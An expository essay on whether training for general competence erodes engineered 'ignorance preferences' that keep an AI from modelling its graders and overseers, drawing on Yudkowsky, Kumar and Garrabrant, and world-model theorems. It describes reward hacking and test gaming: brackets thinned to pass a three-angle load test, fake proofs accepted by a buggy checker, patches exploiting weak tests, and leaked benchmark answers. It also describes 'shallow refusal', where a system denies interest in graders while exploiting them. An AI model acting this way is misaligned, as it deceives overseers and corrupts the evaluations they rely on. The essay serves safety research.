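# Why training for general competence erodes engineered ignorance preferences

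## What an ignorance preference is and why training is said to wear it away

An ignorance preference is a disposition to avoid acquiring or using certain knowledge, which designers deliberately give an AI system. It is one of a group of proposals for making capable AI safer by limiting what the system thinks about. Here, the knowledge concerns the people and programs that check the system's work, and the process that trains it. Supporters hope that a system that knows little about these would find it harder to deceive or manipulate anyone. The main objection is that training erodes the preference, because developers make AI systems capable by rewarding success at a wide range of tasks, and a system often scores better when it knows how its work is graded.

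Suppose a company builds an AI to design machine parts such as brackets and pump housings. Its developers want good designs, and they want the system to have no interest in how its graders judge them. Early in development, they give it a disposition to leave that subject alone. It does not speculate about the simulation that will load-test a bracket, and it does not open the folder of test files. They then train it for months on design tasks scored by those same graders. If the simulation tests each bracket at only three load angles, a version of the system that notices this can remove metal needed only at other angles and outscore a version that designs for every angle. The training process responds only to the score, so the disposition may be gone by the end of training.

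The excluded facts are those the designers want to keep out of the system's thinking. Here, they are how the load test works, what the reviewers tend to like and how the training proceeds. An overseer is anyone or anything that judges, monitors or corrects the system, including human raters, automatic graders and hidden tests. Competence training is training that rewards success at many tasks without regard to the ignorance preference.

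### Four senses of ignorance

"No interest in its graders" could refer to four different traits of the engineering AI, and a system can lose one of them while keeping another.

The system might not know about the load test, in which case it contains no information about the test for questioning or inspection to reveal. Not knowing is a lack of information more than a preference, although a preference might help to preserve it.

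The system might have picked up a little about its graders but not try to learn more. For example, it would not open the grading script or submit odd designs just to see how they score.

A system with an ignorance preference might not use what it knows. If a document in its training data described the three load angles, the system still designs the bracket as it would have without that document, much as a juror tries to set aside evidence that the judge has ruled inadmissible.

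The system might instead give a shallow refusal, in which it declines to discuss its graders when asked but still knows about the three angles and thins the metal between them.

A system with an ignorance preference neither seeks certain information nor uses it if it has it. Ideally, designers would like the system not to know the information at all. Shallow refusal, in which the system merely keeps quiet about what it knows, can look like an ignorance preference. A reviewer who reads only the system's answers cannot easily tell the two apart, though the brackets might reveal the difference.

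### How the training works

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training usually starts with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a document from an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error and makes that change, called a gradient update. The collection includes a great deal about people and some about AI companies and how they train and test their models.

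Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward, a number that represents how well it did. Gradient updates then make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward often comes from a grader, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as the automated process that scores a model's outputs. In programming tasks, the grader may be a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly.

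Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the rule stored in the model's parameters for choosing an action in a given situation. In an ordinary neural network, an ignorance preference is part of that policy and is not stored separately. The updates that improve the engineering AI's brackets therefore act on the same parameters that hold its disposition to leave the graders alone.

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, and adds that even a policy can contain one implicitly. So the engineering AI's world model need not be a component that someone could find and edit. The paper also notes that a world model need only capture the properties of the environment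 that matter for its purpose, so it could, at least in principle, leave out the graders.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how it is trained and what circumstances it is in. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call one use of that knowledge "metagaming", a term from tabletop games, where a player chooses a move based on something they know from outside the game. In an AI model, metagaming is reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. If the design brief lists the three load angles, a model that thinks about them is just reading the brief. But if the brief doesn't list them and the model starts to wonder which angles a hidden test might cover, it is metagaming, even if it guesses wrong.

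### Origins of the proposal

The proposal goes back at least to *Epistemic exclusion* (2015), a short wiki entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An epistemic exclusion is a hypothetical design limit that stops an AI from modeling some part of reality, or restricts it to tools that can't produce the best possible predictions about that part. Ideally the AI would also "not want to model" it. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build such a limit, and he expected trouble because most facts are linked to many others. But he said a practical exclusion might only need to be good enough.

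The wish that the AI should not want the knowledge relates to what Yudkowsky calls reflective stability. A limit is reflectively stable if an AI that can examine and alter itself would choose to keep it. The forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a hypothetical AI whose designers have blocked it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI notices the block, suspects that those superintelligences might have put it there, and removes it to be safe. The worry about competence training does not depend on such deliberation, because gradient updates can change a disposition that the system has never examined.

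Yudkowsky's main example of an exclusion was the behaviorist genie. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks on command. According to *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles about AI alignment, such a system would understand materials and technology very well but model minds only with simple models from an approved list. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which dates from a time when, according to Arbital, talk about people's inner mental life carried little prestige. The restriction is meant to keep the AI from deceiving or manipulating its programmers, make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself, and prevent "mindcrime", the creation and mistreatment of simulated people detailed enough to have experiences of their own.

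Arbital describes two broad designs. In one, the system detects when a modelling problem is about to turn into a problem about minds and routes it to the approved models. In the other, the system uses only known algorithms, does not improve itself, and has little ability to model people because its makers shaped it that way. Only the first system has something like an ignorance preference, because the second just lacks a skill.

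Yudkowsky later returned to the idea in a list of design principles he wrote for a work of fiction, as he explains in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. A reader reposted the list as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. One principle, "Behaviorism", is that the system should not model other minds in predictively accurate detail. Another, "Domaining", is that it should find out only what its task requires and keep separate subjects separate, so a system working out how to build a molecular manipulator should not be reasoning about its operators at the same time. Such a system is very nearly the engineering AI. It is ignorant in the sense of not using knowledge, since it may well have some simple model of its operators that it leaves out of the design work.

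### The case for doing without human models

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the fullest argument for the approach in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They urged researchers to put more effort into safe designs without human models, by which they meant anything in an AI that models human preferences, approval or thinking.

In the central example, a city wants an advanced AI to design its public transport, and the developers are fairly confident, though not certain, that the AI is safe. They run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, then on stranger data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. The developers must then decide whether to run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes.

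Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends a good deal on whether the AI models humans. If it does not, it cannot aim to look good to the reviewers, so their approval is decent evidence of a good design. If it does, the design may be fitted to winning the reviewers' approval as much as to meeting the passengers' needs. Where those two goals conflict, the check will tend to miss the problem, because the check is itself human judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the AI's outputs and the auditing process, meaning that each reveals more about the other. In the same way, when a student studies old exam papers, the mark shows less about how well the student knows the subject.

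This part of the argument does not really depend on whether the auditor is human. A hidden load test gives independent evidence about a bracket only if the engineering AI did not design the bracket for the test.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models does not fully remove the problem. Developers reject bad designs they notice and debug the system, which over many rounds favours designs whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this outer loop a weaker pressure than a search inside the AI for whatever people will approve, because it acts less often. Months of graded training fall somewhere between the two, because the selection happens outside the AI, as in debugging, but an enormous number of times.

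They also argue that a system without human models is less able to manipulate people. A good psychological model helps an AI predict which mistakes its overseers will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. They add that a system that models people is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a small error could turn the first into the second.

Bugs would also have milder consequences. If developers have a sound theory of safe AI but implement it badly, the system will behave in some unintended way that depends on what it knows. If it knows little about human preferences, that behaviour is less likely to affect them. In Kumar and Garrabrant's toy example, a flipped sign makes a system minimise what it should maximise. This would be a nuisance in a puzzle-solver, but could be about the worst outcome possible in a system that represents human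 values accurately. If an AI cares about human values, outsiders could also threaten those values to influence it. Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative worries, mindcrime and the chance that a system built to predict people will come to contain agents with their own aims, though they think human models raise the second risk only slightly.

They did not present any of this as decisive, and they admitted that such a system might be hard to put to good use. But they thought developers should settle the question early, because human modelling should be done very well or not at all. They suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

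Developers of the leading AI systems start by training them on human text, so a present-day engineering AI would begin its specialised training with plenty of information about people and a fair amount about graders. Its designers largely cannot keep it ignorant of these subjects, so they have to rely on a preference for ignorance.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes another way to keep a system ignorant. Its "Scientist AI" would only form theories to explain data and give probabilities for answers to questions. It would have no lasting goals and no situational awareness. This ignorance is supposed to come from the system's design rather than from a disposition to avoid knowledge, although the paper considers how the system might come to act like an agent anyway.

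Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, writes the disposition into the goal itself. Garcia's "oblivious agent" maximises

u(s, K) = −k(u′(s)) + u′(s),

where s is a state of the world, K is what the agent knows, u′ is a part of its goal that it cannot inspect, and k measures how much it knows about that hidden part. The agent can use u′ as a black box to score an option, but it forgets the score once it has chosen, and it cannot delete anything else from its memory. Reasoning that revealed the hidden goal would therefore lower its score for good, so a rational agent leaves that reasoning undone. This is not seeking, in a single equation. But the excluded fact is the agent's own goal. The agent needs a good model of its designers, because it stays in line by predicting when they would correct it and so teach it what it does not want to learn. The penalty is also a fixed term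 in Garcia's equation, whereas the engineering AI's disposition sits in parameters that training keeps changing.

### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a model an ignorance preference, trains it for competence and measures how much of the preference is left. Such an experiment would settle whether training wears the preference away. Without one, the case that it does is mostly indirect. The case has five premises and draws on theorems, experiments with other dispositions and observations of models that never had such a preference.

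1. Success at many tasks requires an accurate world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a formal version. If an agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible performance, stays within a set bound across a sufficiently diverse set of simple tasks, the agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

2. Facts about overseers and training are part of what pays. When a grader decides the score, the grader is one of the things worth predicting. Højmark and colleagues describe tracking the grader's preferences as a general strategy that scores well across many environments, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that metagaming may be broadly useful for getting high reward.

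3. Training strengthens what pays and weakens what costs. If the ignorance preference makes the engineering AI pass up points that it could have had, the gradient updates will push against the preference.

4. The cheapest adjustment leaves a refusal on the surface. The lost points come back as soon as the system starts to use the excluded facts. It need not start to talk about them, so the polite refusal to discuss graders can stay exactly as it was.

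5. Known protections fail or cost too much. Designers could try to shield the preference during training, or keep the excluded facts away from the system. The premise holds that each such measure either gives way under continued training or takes so much competence with it that developers will not accept the price.

If all five hold, the engineering AI finishes its months of training with a working knowledge of its graders, but still says, when asked, that it has no interest in them.

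An accurate world model that covers only metal fatigue and machining tolerances doesn't threaten the preference, so the argument also needs the claim about overseers. These two claims are about what the tasks require, and they would matter for any training method that worked. The claim that updates push against a preference that lowers reward is specific to reinforcement learning. Someone could accept all three claims and still think the preference worth having, either because developers could see training remove it and repair the loss, or because some protection works without unacceptable drawbacks. The last two premises are meant to rule out those replies.

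The knowledge can also return in two ways. In erosion, the preference weakens. The engineering AI starts thinking about the load test, and later it opens the test files. In bypass, the preference stays formally intact, but the system develops a substitute for the excluded knowledge. Over many updates, it learns to make brackets thick in three directions and thin in all the others, without ever forming the thought that the simulation checks three angles.

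## Does being good at many tasks require an accurate model of the world?

The argument that training wears away an ignorance preference assumes that an agent needs an accurate world model to succeed at many tasks. Decision theorists proved long ago that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by taking free information, which is a weaker claim. Since 2025, researchers have proved that, in simple mathematical environments, an agent that reliably achieves a wide range of goals must have accurate information about how its environment works.

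### The value of free information

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses, and that it expects to gain if there is any chance the observation will change its choice. An ideal agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and it revises those probabilities by Bayes's rule when it learns something. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes an earlier version of the idea in an unpublished manuscript that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another in a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

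Suppose the engineering AI must choose between two brackets for a hidden load test. It assigns a probability of 0.4 to the test covering only three angles and 0.6 to it covering every angle. The thin bracket has metal only where loads from those three angles require it. The full bracket can bear loads from every angle but is heavier.

| Design | Score if the test covers three angles (0.4) | Score if the test covers every angle (0.6) | Expected score |
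|---|---|---|---|
| Thin bracket | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Full bracket | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without further information, the AI submits the full bracket and expects 6 points. If it can open the test file first, it submits the thin bracket when the file lists three angles and the full bracket otherwise. This raises its expected score to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6 points, a gain of 1.6.

Good's proof generalises this sum. For each possible observation k and each option j, let g(k, j) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected payoff of j given k. An agent that looks first can pick the best option for each observation, so its expected payoff is Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). An agent that does not look must pick one option for all observations, so its expected payoff is at most maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). The first total can never be smaller than the second, because an agent that looks can still pick the same option for every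 observation.

An observation can help without being fully reliable. If the AI has only an old copy of the test file, which it thinks has an 80% chance of being right, opening the copy still raises its expected score from 6 to 6.56. At 60%, opening the copy would not raise the expected score. Even if the copy listed three angles, the AI would put the chance of a three-angle test at only 0.5 and the thin bracket's expected score at 5, so it would submit the full bracket whatever it read.

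### When an agent has reason not to look

Good's theorem applies only when looking is free. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that "free" rules out anything the agent itself considers a drawback, so the theorem does not apply if the agent dislikes having the knowledge it would gain. An ignorance preference relies on this exception. An AI that cared only about its score would have no reason to leave the test file closed, so its designers must make it care about something else.

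Suppose the AI dislikes knowing about the load test as much as losing c points. It will then leave the file closed if c is more than 1.6 and open it if c is less. A dislike worth one point would keep the AI from looking out of idle curiosity, but it would not stop the AI here. In general, an agent with such a dislike will look once the expected gain from the information outweighs its dislike of knowing.

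That gain can grow with the number of tasks. If the same test scores every bracket, the AI needs to open the file only once, and it expects to gain 1.6 points on each bracket it designs afterwards. A 100-point dislike of learning about the test would then outweigh the gain from 62 brackets but not from 63. If the AI also dislikes using the knowledge, it loses c points again for every bracket it designs with the test in mind, so a two-point dislike would hold however many brackets it made. Designers who want an ignorance preference to survive in a general-purpose system therefore have a reason to make the AI dislike using the knowledge as well as acquiring it. In either case, an AI that acts on the dislike gets 6 points from a grader that records only the score, when it could have expected 7.6.

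An agent may also refuse to look because looking changes the situation. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. Looking can also change what other people do. If the reviewers log every visit to the test folder and switch to testing every angle whenever the AI opens it, the AI gains nothing by looking, and if they also deduct a point, it loses. But this gives the AI a reason to avoid getting caught, and that reason disappears if it can read the file unnoticed. An ignorance preference should hold even when nobody is watching, so it cannot depend on how others react.

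Good's proof also assumes that the agent trusts itself to learn correctly from what it sees and to choose well afterwards. Ahmed and Salow describe a case where looking reliably misleads. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is "odd". The reverse happens when the hand points at an even number. Someone is offered bets on odd and even, each costing 60 cents and returning a dollar if it wins. They should not bet without looking, but after looking they will always buy the losing bet. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work like this. Even if it can, the case does little to protect an ignorance preference, because a file that lists three angles is not misleading in this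 way.

Some theories of rational choice reject Good's conclusion. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. Skyrms shows that an agent following it would sometimes turn down free information. In his example, an experimenter has put a million dollars in a closed box only if a fairly accurate test predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. The agent declines to peek into the box because after peeking it would take the $1,000 as well, which would be a sign that the box is empty. Here too, the refusal depends on someone else's prediction, not on a dislike of knowledge.

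### A theorem about general agents

Good's theorem shows when an agent should want information, but not that a successful agent must have it. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from acting and reacting without any internal representation. The good regulator theorem of 1970 seemed to contradict this, since its slogan was that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but it used the word "model" so loosely that a controller that always did the same thing could count as one.

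In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a more substantive result. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can take finitely many actions in each. The transition probability P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. These probabilities stay fixed, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with a known limit on their error.

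The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these simple goals in a fixed order, and the number combined is the goal's depth, n. Goals can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

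The theorem assumes a level of competence and nothing about how the agent works inside. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent could repair the machine or find the engineer 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose someone wants to find out what the agent's choices imply about P, the chance that an alloy sheet cracks when the agent bends it in a certain press. They set a goal that the agent can meet either by pressing a green button and then getting at most k cracked sheets in m attempts, or by pressing a red button and then getting more than k. The agent can't influence whether a sheet cracks, so it does best by pressing the button for the likelier result. Red is the better bet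 when k is small and green when k is large, so they raise k one step at a time and note where the agent switches.

A perfect agent switches at the median number of cracks, which is never more than one away from m × P. If it switches at about 30 out of 100, it is acting as though a sheet cracks about 30% of the time, and that must be close to the truth. An imperfect agent can switch too early or too late, but only where the bet it picks succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the other. By repeating the procedure for every transition, the questioner gets a complete model of the environment without looking inside the agent.

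If P̂ is the estimate that the questioner recovers, its error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, so 25 attempts need a depth of 51. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error at that depth is at most about 0.105, so the estimate is between 0.395 and 0.605. At a depth of 5,001, which is roughly a hundred times as deep, the error is at most about 0.0105, a tenth of the limit at 51.

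Even an agent that achieves its goals only occasionally must have an accurate model if those goals are very long. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. The limit on its model's error is then about 0.32 at a depth of 51, which is a weak constraint, but it falls to about 0.03 at a depth of 5,001.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how much ignorance must reduce the agent's performance on some goal. Suppose the agent's choices imply that sheets crack 70% of the time when the true figure is 50%. An error of 0.2 at a depth of 51 is possible only if δ is at least 0.75. So there must be some goal of that depth or less at which the agent succeeds no more than a quarter as often as it could. But it may be a goal nobody would set, such as cracking more than 15 sheets out of 25.

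### What the experiment tested

The DeepMind researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random wandering that ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents at each length, and estimated all the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents and goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for the most experienced agents and goals of depth 200 or more.

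Deeper goals reduced the error only slightly for the least experienced agents, from 0.171 to 0.155, but more than halved it for the most experienced, from 0.066 to 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The procedure still gave good estimates as long as the agent did well on average.

However, the experiment is limited evidence that competence produces world models. Each agent built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, so the researchers were recovering a model they knew was there. They did not test whether a system designed without a model develops one when it learns to do many things. For evidence that this happens, the paper relies on its proof and on earlier studies that found signs of implicit models in neural networks.

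### Where the theorem stops

An agent with only immediate goals might have a world model, but it does not need one. The paper's second theorem shows that when an agent is optimal at bringing about a desired state at the next step, the size of any transition probability cannot be inferred from its choices. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. For instance, in an environment where every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal whether the chance of success is 0.1 or 0.9.

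Designers could try to use this exemption to protect an ignorance preference, but it is narrower than it may seem, because knowing which action works best is itself a kind of knowledge. An engineering AI that submitted one drawing per task could learn that thin brackets score best without estimating how often they pass or knowing why, which would be a case of bypass.

The model can also miss rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.001, then at a depth of 51 and with δ = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.0067. That is more than six times the probability, so a competent agent could behave as though the event never happens. It could ignore the possibility of a spot check, for example, if reviewers check only one bracket in a thousand, though deeper goals would reduce the allowed error.

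The theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes the information, but it also leaves open whether the agent consults that information when it plans. The paper makes no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The engineering AI could satisfy the theorem with a large set of habits that happen to fit the alloy's behaviour.

An agent could be ignorant in the sense that it has accurate information that never affects what it does, as a juror might with inadmissible evidence. But the theorem derives the agent's model from its choices, and an agent whose choices ignored how often the alloy cracks would lose some of the bets. Where the theorem applies, the agent's behaviour must depend on the facts. This could be because the agent reasons about them or because training has fitted its habits to them.

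### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random and always see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions.

For agents that choose at random, the result holds if δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could meet the standard by flipping a coin for every question. Exactly one of the two bets must come true, so the coin flip wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. Below one half, randomness weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the error after 25 attempts is about 0.19, against about 0.105 for an agent that does not randomise. After 2,500 attempts, the bounds are about 0.013 and 0.0105.

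The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals still refer to the true states. Suppose the goal is for a weld to have no internal cracks, and the agent cannot see inside the weld. To choose well between two ways of welding, it still needs to know how often each one causes cracks. If the goal is only for a gauge to show green, the agent needs to know about the gauge but not about cracks. Cifuentes notes that an agent with goals of this second kind can be optimal without knowing the true transition probabilities.

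In the proof for hidden states, the agent can act at random after its opening bet until it has made all its attempts, because nothing penalises it for being slow. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if time mattered. But Cifuentes also shows that when the agent sees the full state, much simpler goals are enough to reveal its model. The agent need only choose between two fixed sequences of events, such as one cracked sheet or ten sound ones in a row.

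Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal. The agent only has to do well on average over a set of test goals, which is a more realistic standard for systems that are good at most things and very bad at a few. Nayebi also proves that if an agent's memory doesn't distinguish between two histories that call for opposite bets, and the odds in each case are clear, the agent must do badly in at least one of them. An agent made to forget a fact therefore does worse wherever that fact would have changed the right choice. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers agents that receive no label identifying their task or environment. Whatever such an agent knows about its environment has to be in its memory of what has happened so far.

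### What follows for excluded facts

Even a very capable agent does not need an accurate model of everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if goals can be deep enough, any imperfect agent will fall below any fixed standard of success on some goal. Their proof covers agents that choose without randomness, based only on the current state and the goal. They conclude that real agents have accurate models of the parts of the environment where they perform well, but may be completely wrong about parts that their tasks do not involve.

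Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of 625 cells. They first checked where an agent's choices matched the true transition probabilities. When they put a key and a door in places that passed the check, the agent found near-optimal routes to both. Ignorance of the places that failed did not hurt the agent's performance until a task depended on them. When the researchers put a pen and paper there, the same agent wandered erratically and often got stuck in loops.

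Nayebi states the general principle that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Competence therefore requires knowledge of an excluded fact only if success at the agent's goals depends on that fact.

Suppose the engineering AI's goals are about how metal parts perform, such as a bracket holding a given weight at any angle for ten years. To achieve many such goals, it needs a good model of fatigue and machining, but it doesn't need a model of the load test. If the goal is instead for the bracket to pass the load test, the chance of passing is one of the transition probabilities that determine whether the AI succeeds. If an AI reliably achieved many multi-step goals of this kind, its policy would have to encode that probability, whether or not the AI had a preference for ignorance.

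The theorem does not determine which description is right, because whoever applies it chooses what counts as a state and which goals to include. Whether overseers belong to the relevant environment therefore depends on the tasks that developers actually set, and on how general the agent is supposed to be. An agent competent at every multi-step goal in a world containing its overseers would have to know how they behave, because some of those goals would be about them. An agent competent at a great many engineering goals could still be ignorant of its overseers' behavior, and it could lack a model of the load test unless it was also skilled at passing that test.

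## When facts about overseers and training help with other tasks

A capable agent needs an accurate model only of the things its tasks depend on. Competence training can therefore erode an ignorance preference only if facts about overseers and training help the system score well. These facts are useless for some tasks and almost essential for others.

### A test for when a fact is worth knowing

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test based on causal influence diagrams. Each diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its score and each relevant fact. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means that the agent sees the fact before choosing.

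A fact X has value of information if the best possible agent would expect a higher score when it sees X than when it does not:

V*(with X → D) > V*(without X → D),

where D is the decision and V* is the highest expected score that any policy can reach. The hidden load test meets this definition, because the engineering AI expects a higher score if it can open the test file first. The definition excludes anything the decision itself causes, since the agent could not see it before choosing.

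Calculating V* requires a full set of probabilities, which developers rarely have, but the structure of the diagram can sometimes show without them that X is not worth knowing. To check, one draws an arrow from X to the decision, then lists the decision and everything the agent sees besides X. X can be worth knowing only if an open path connects it to a score that the decision affects. A path is normally closed if it runs through something on the list. For example, someone looking at the ground learns nothing more from a weather forecast about whether the ground is wet now.

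The rule reverses where two arrows meet at a common effect, so that path is closed unless the list includes the effect or one of its consequences. Knowing the quality of a casting normally doesn't help you predict how harsh a load test is. But if a bracket failed the test and you learn that its casting was sound, it is more likely that the test was harsh.

If every path is closed, X is worthless whatever the probabilities are, but if any path is open, X is worth something for at least some probabilities. Everitt and colleagues gave the first correct proof of the second claim. They also point out that the diagrams can't be used to compare the strength of incentives, so with an open path X may be worth half the marks or almost nothing.

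### Proofs, code and essays

Suppose an AI writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The AI sees the theorem and the checker's rules, and it scores a point if the checker accepts its proof. The people who wrote the checker and chose the theorem affect the score only through the rules and the theorem, which the AI can already see. Knowing about these people would not raise the best possible score, so an ignorance preference would not reduce the system's score.

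This is true only if the checker follows its own rules. A bug affects the score without showing up in anything the AI sees, so it helps the AI to know about the bug. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that could make them report success for an invalid proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three such proofs among those claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system trained with reinforcement learning.

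*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes the same problem during training. The reward function checked proofs too loosely, and the system got good at producing fake proofs that passed. When the developers fixed the reward function, the cheating mostly stopped and the share of valid proofs rose. Neither case shows that a system understood the checker, because training could have reinforced fake proofs that happened to pass, which would be a form of bypass.

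An AI has more to guess when its work is graded by software tests. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, the AI reads a description of a fault in a real software project and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix it. The patch must then pass tests the AI can't see. The description rarely specifies everything those tests check, so knowing about the tests can still improve the AI's score.

Some tests require more than the task description does, such as one exact error message when several would be reasonable. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses 112 SWE-bench tasks for which all three human annotators thought the tests might reject valid repairs. Suppose the tests accept only one of three equally plausible messages. Knowing the tests would raise an AI's chance of passing from one in three, if it guessed, to 100%. If one task in 20 were like this, the overall pass rate would rise by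 about 3.3 percentage points.

Other tests accept incomplete work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stricter tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests, and rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). In one task, a correct patch had to convert non-text passwords to text, but the original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. The rejection rate shows how much incomplete work the original tests accepted, but not how often agents exploited them, since the failures may have been honest mistakes. An AI that knew where the gaps were could skip the work that the tests didn't check.

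Even if the AI never sees the tests, facts about the people who wrote them can help it pass them. SWE-bench uses tests that a project's developers originally wrote to check a particular repair. An AI that knows this has a reason to imitate the original developer's habits, down to the phrasing of error messages, instead of choosing the simplest valid solution.

When an AI writes an essay, the rater's judgement is the score. The essay question does not reveal everything about the rater's tastes, so knowing more about them can almost always help the AI score higher. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared AI scorers with human raters and found that the AI scorers were consistently harsher on traits such as grammar and conventions. A writer who knew that an AI would mark the essay could spend more time on commas and less on the argument. In *LLM-REVal* (2025),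 researchers had a language model rephrase research papers without changing their content. AI reviewers gave one group of papers an average score of 5.69 before the rephrasing and 5.94 after 40% polishing, a rise that could be enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

Better tests would make knowledge of the tests less useful, but predicting a rater would still help even if the rater were better. An essay is supposed to suit its readers, so ordinary writing skill is part of what helps a writer please the rater. Designers who want the AI to ignore its rater would have to separate the rater's tastes from what readers in general find clear and persuasive, and there is no obvious boundary between the two.

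### A measured payoff

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an example of how much a model can gain from information about a test. The test was BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that a model answers by searching the web. In a run where several copies of the model worked together, Anthropic's detection system flagged 11 "unintended solutions". Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those 11 questions, and the model still got eight right. Its score fell by three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

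*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: web pages that reveal only a benchmark's name or a question's identifier, pages that repeat the question, and pages that also give the answer. An agent can come across an answer without realising it is being tested, but an agent that recognised the benchmark would know that an answer key might exist, so awareness of the test would be useful too.

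An ignorance preference might not be safe from training even if keeping it means only three fewer correct answers in 1,266 questions. If this had been training and the grader had only counted correct answers, it would have rewarded all 11 solutions. The eight questions that the model could answer anyway would then have reinforced the shortcut as much as the three that it could not.

### The basement and the number 333

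Even if designers accept that facts about overseers are valuable and try to keep those facts from the system, it can often work them out from other things it needs to know.

Yudkowsky illustrates this by asking how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything very well except what is in your basement, which it neither knows nor wants to know. A row of freezers there would raise the electricity bill, and a flood would bring a plumber. An AI that has to predict bills and plumbers' visits will do better if it tracks something that varies with conditions in the basement. Yudkowsky expected that many simple attempts at exclusion would lead the AI to build something that was not technically a model of the basement but played the same role.

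Yudkowsky's other example is a very good mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. Under the rule of casting out nines, a number is divisible by nine exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 333 add up to nine, so anyone who applies the rule knows that 333 is not prime. The mathematician would have to avoid the rule whenever 333 came up. Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if someone told the mathematician to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). The answer is 333, so anyone who does the multiplication can see that 3 and 111 are factors of 333.

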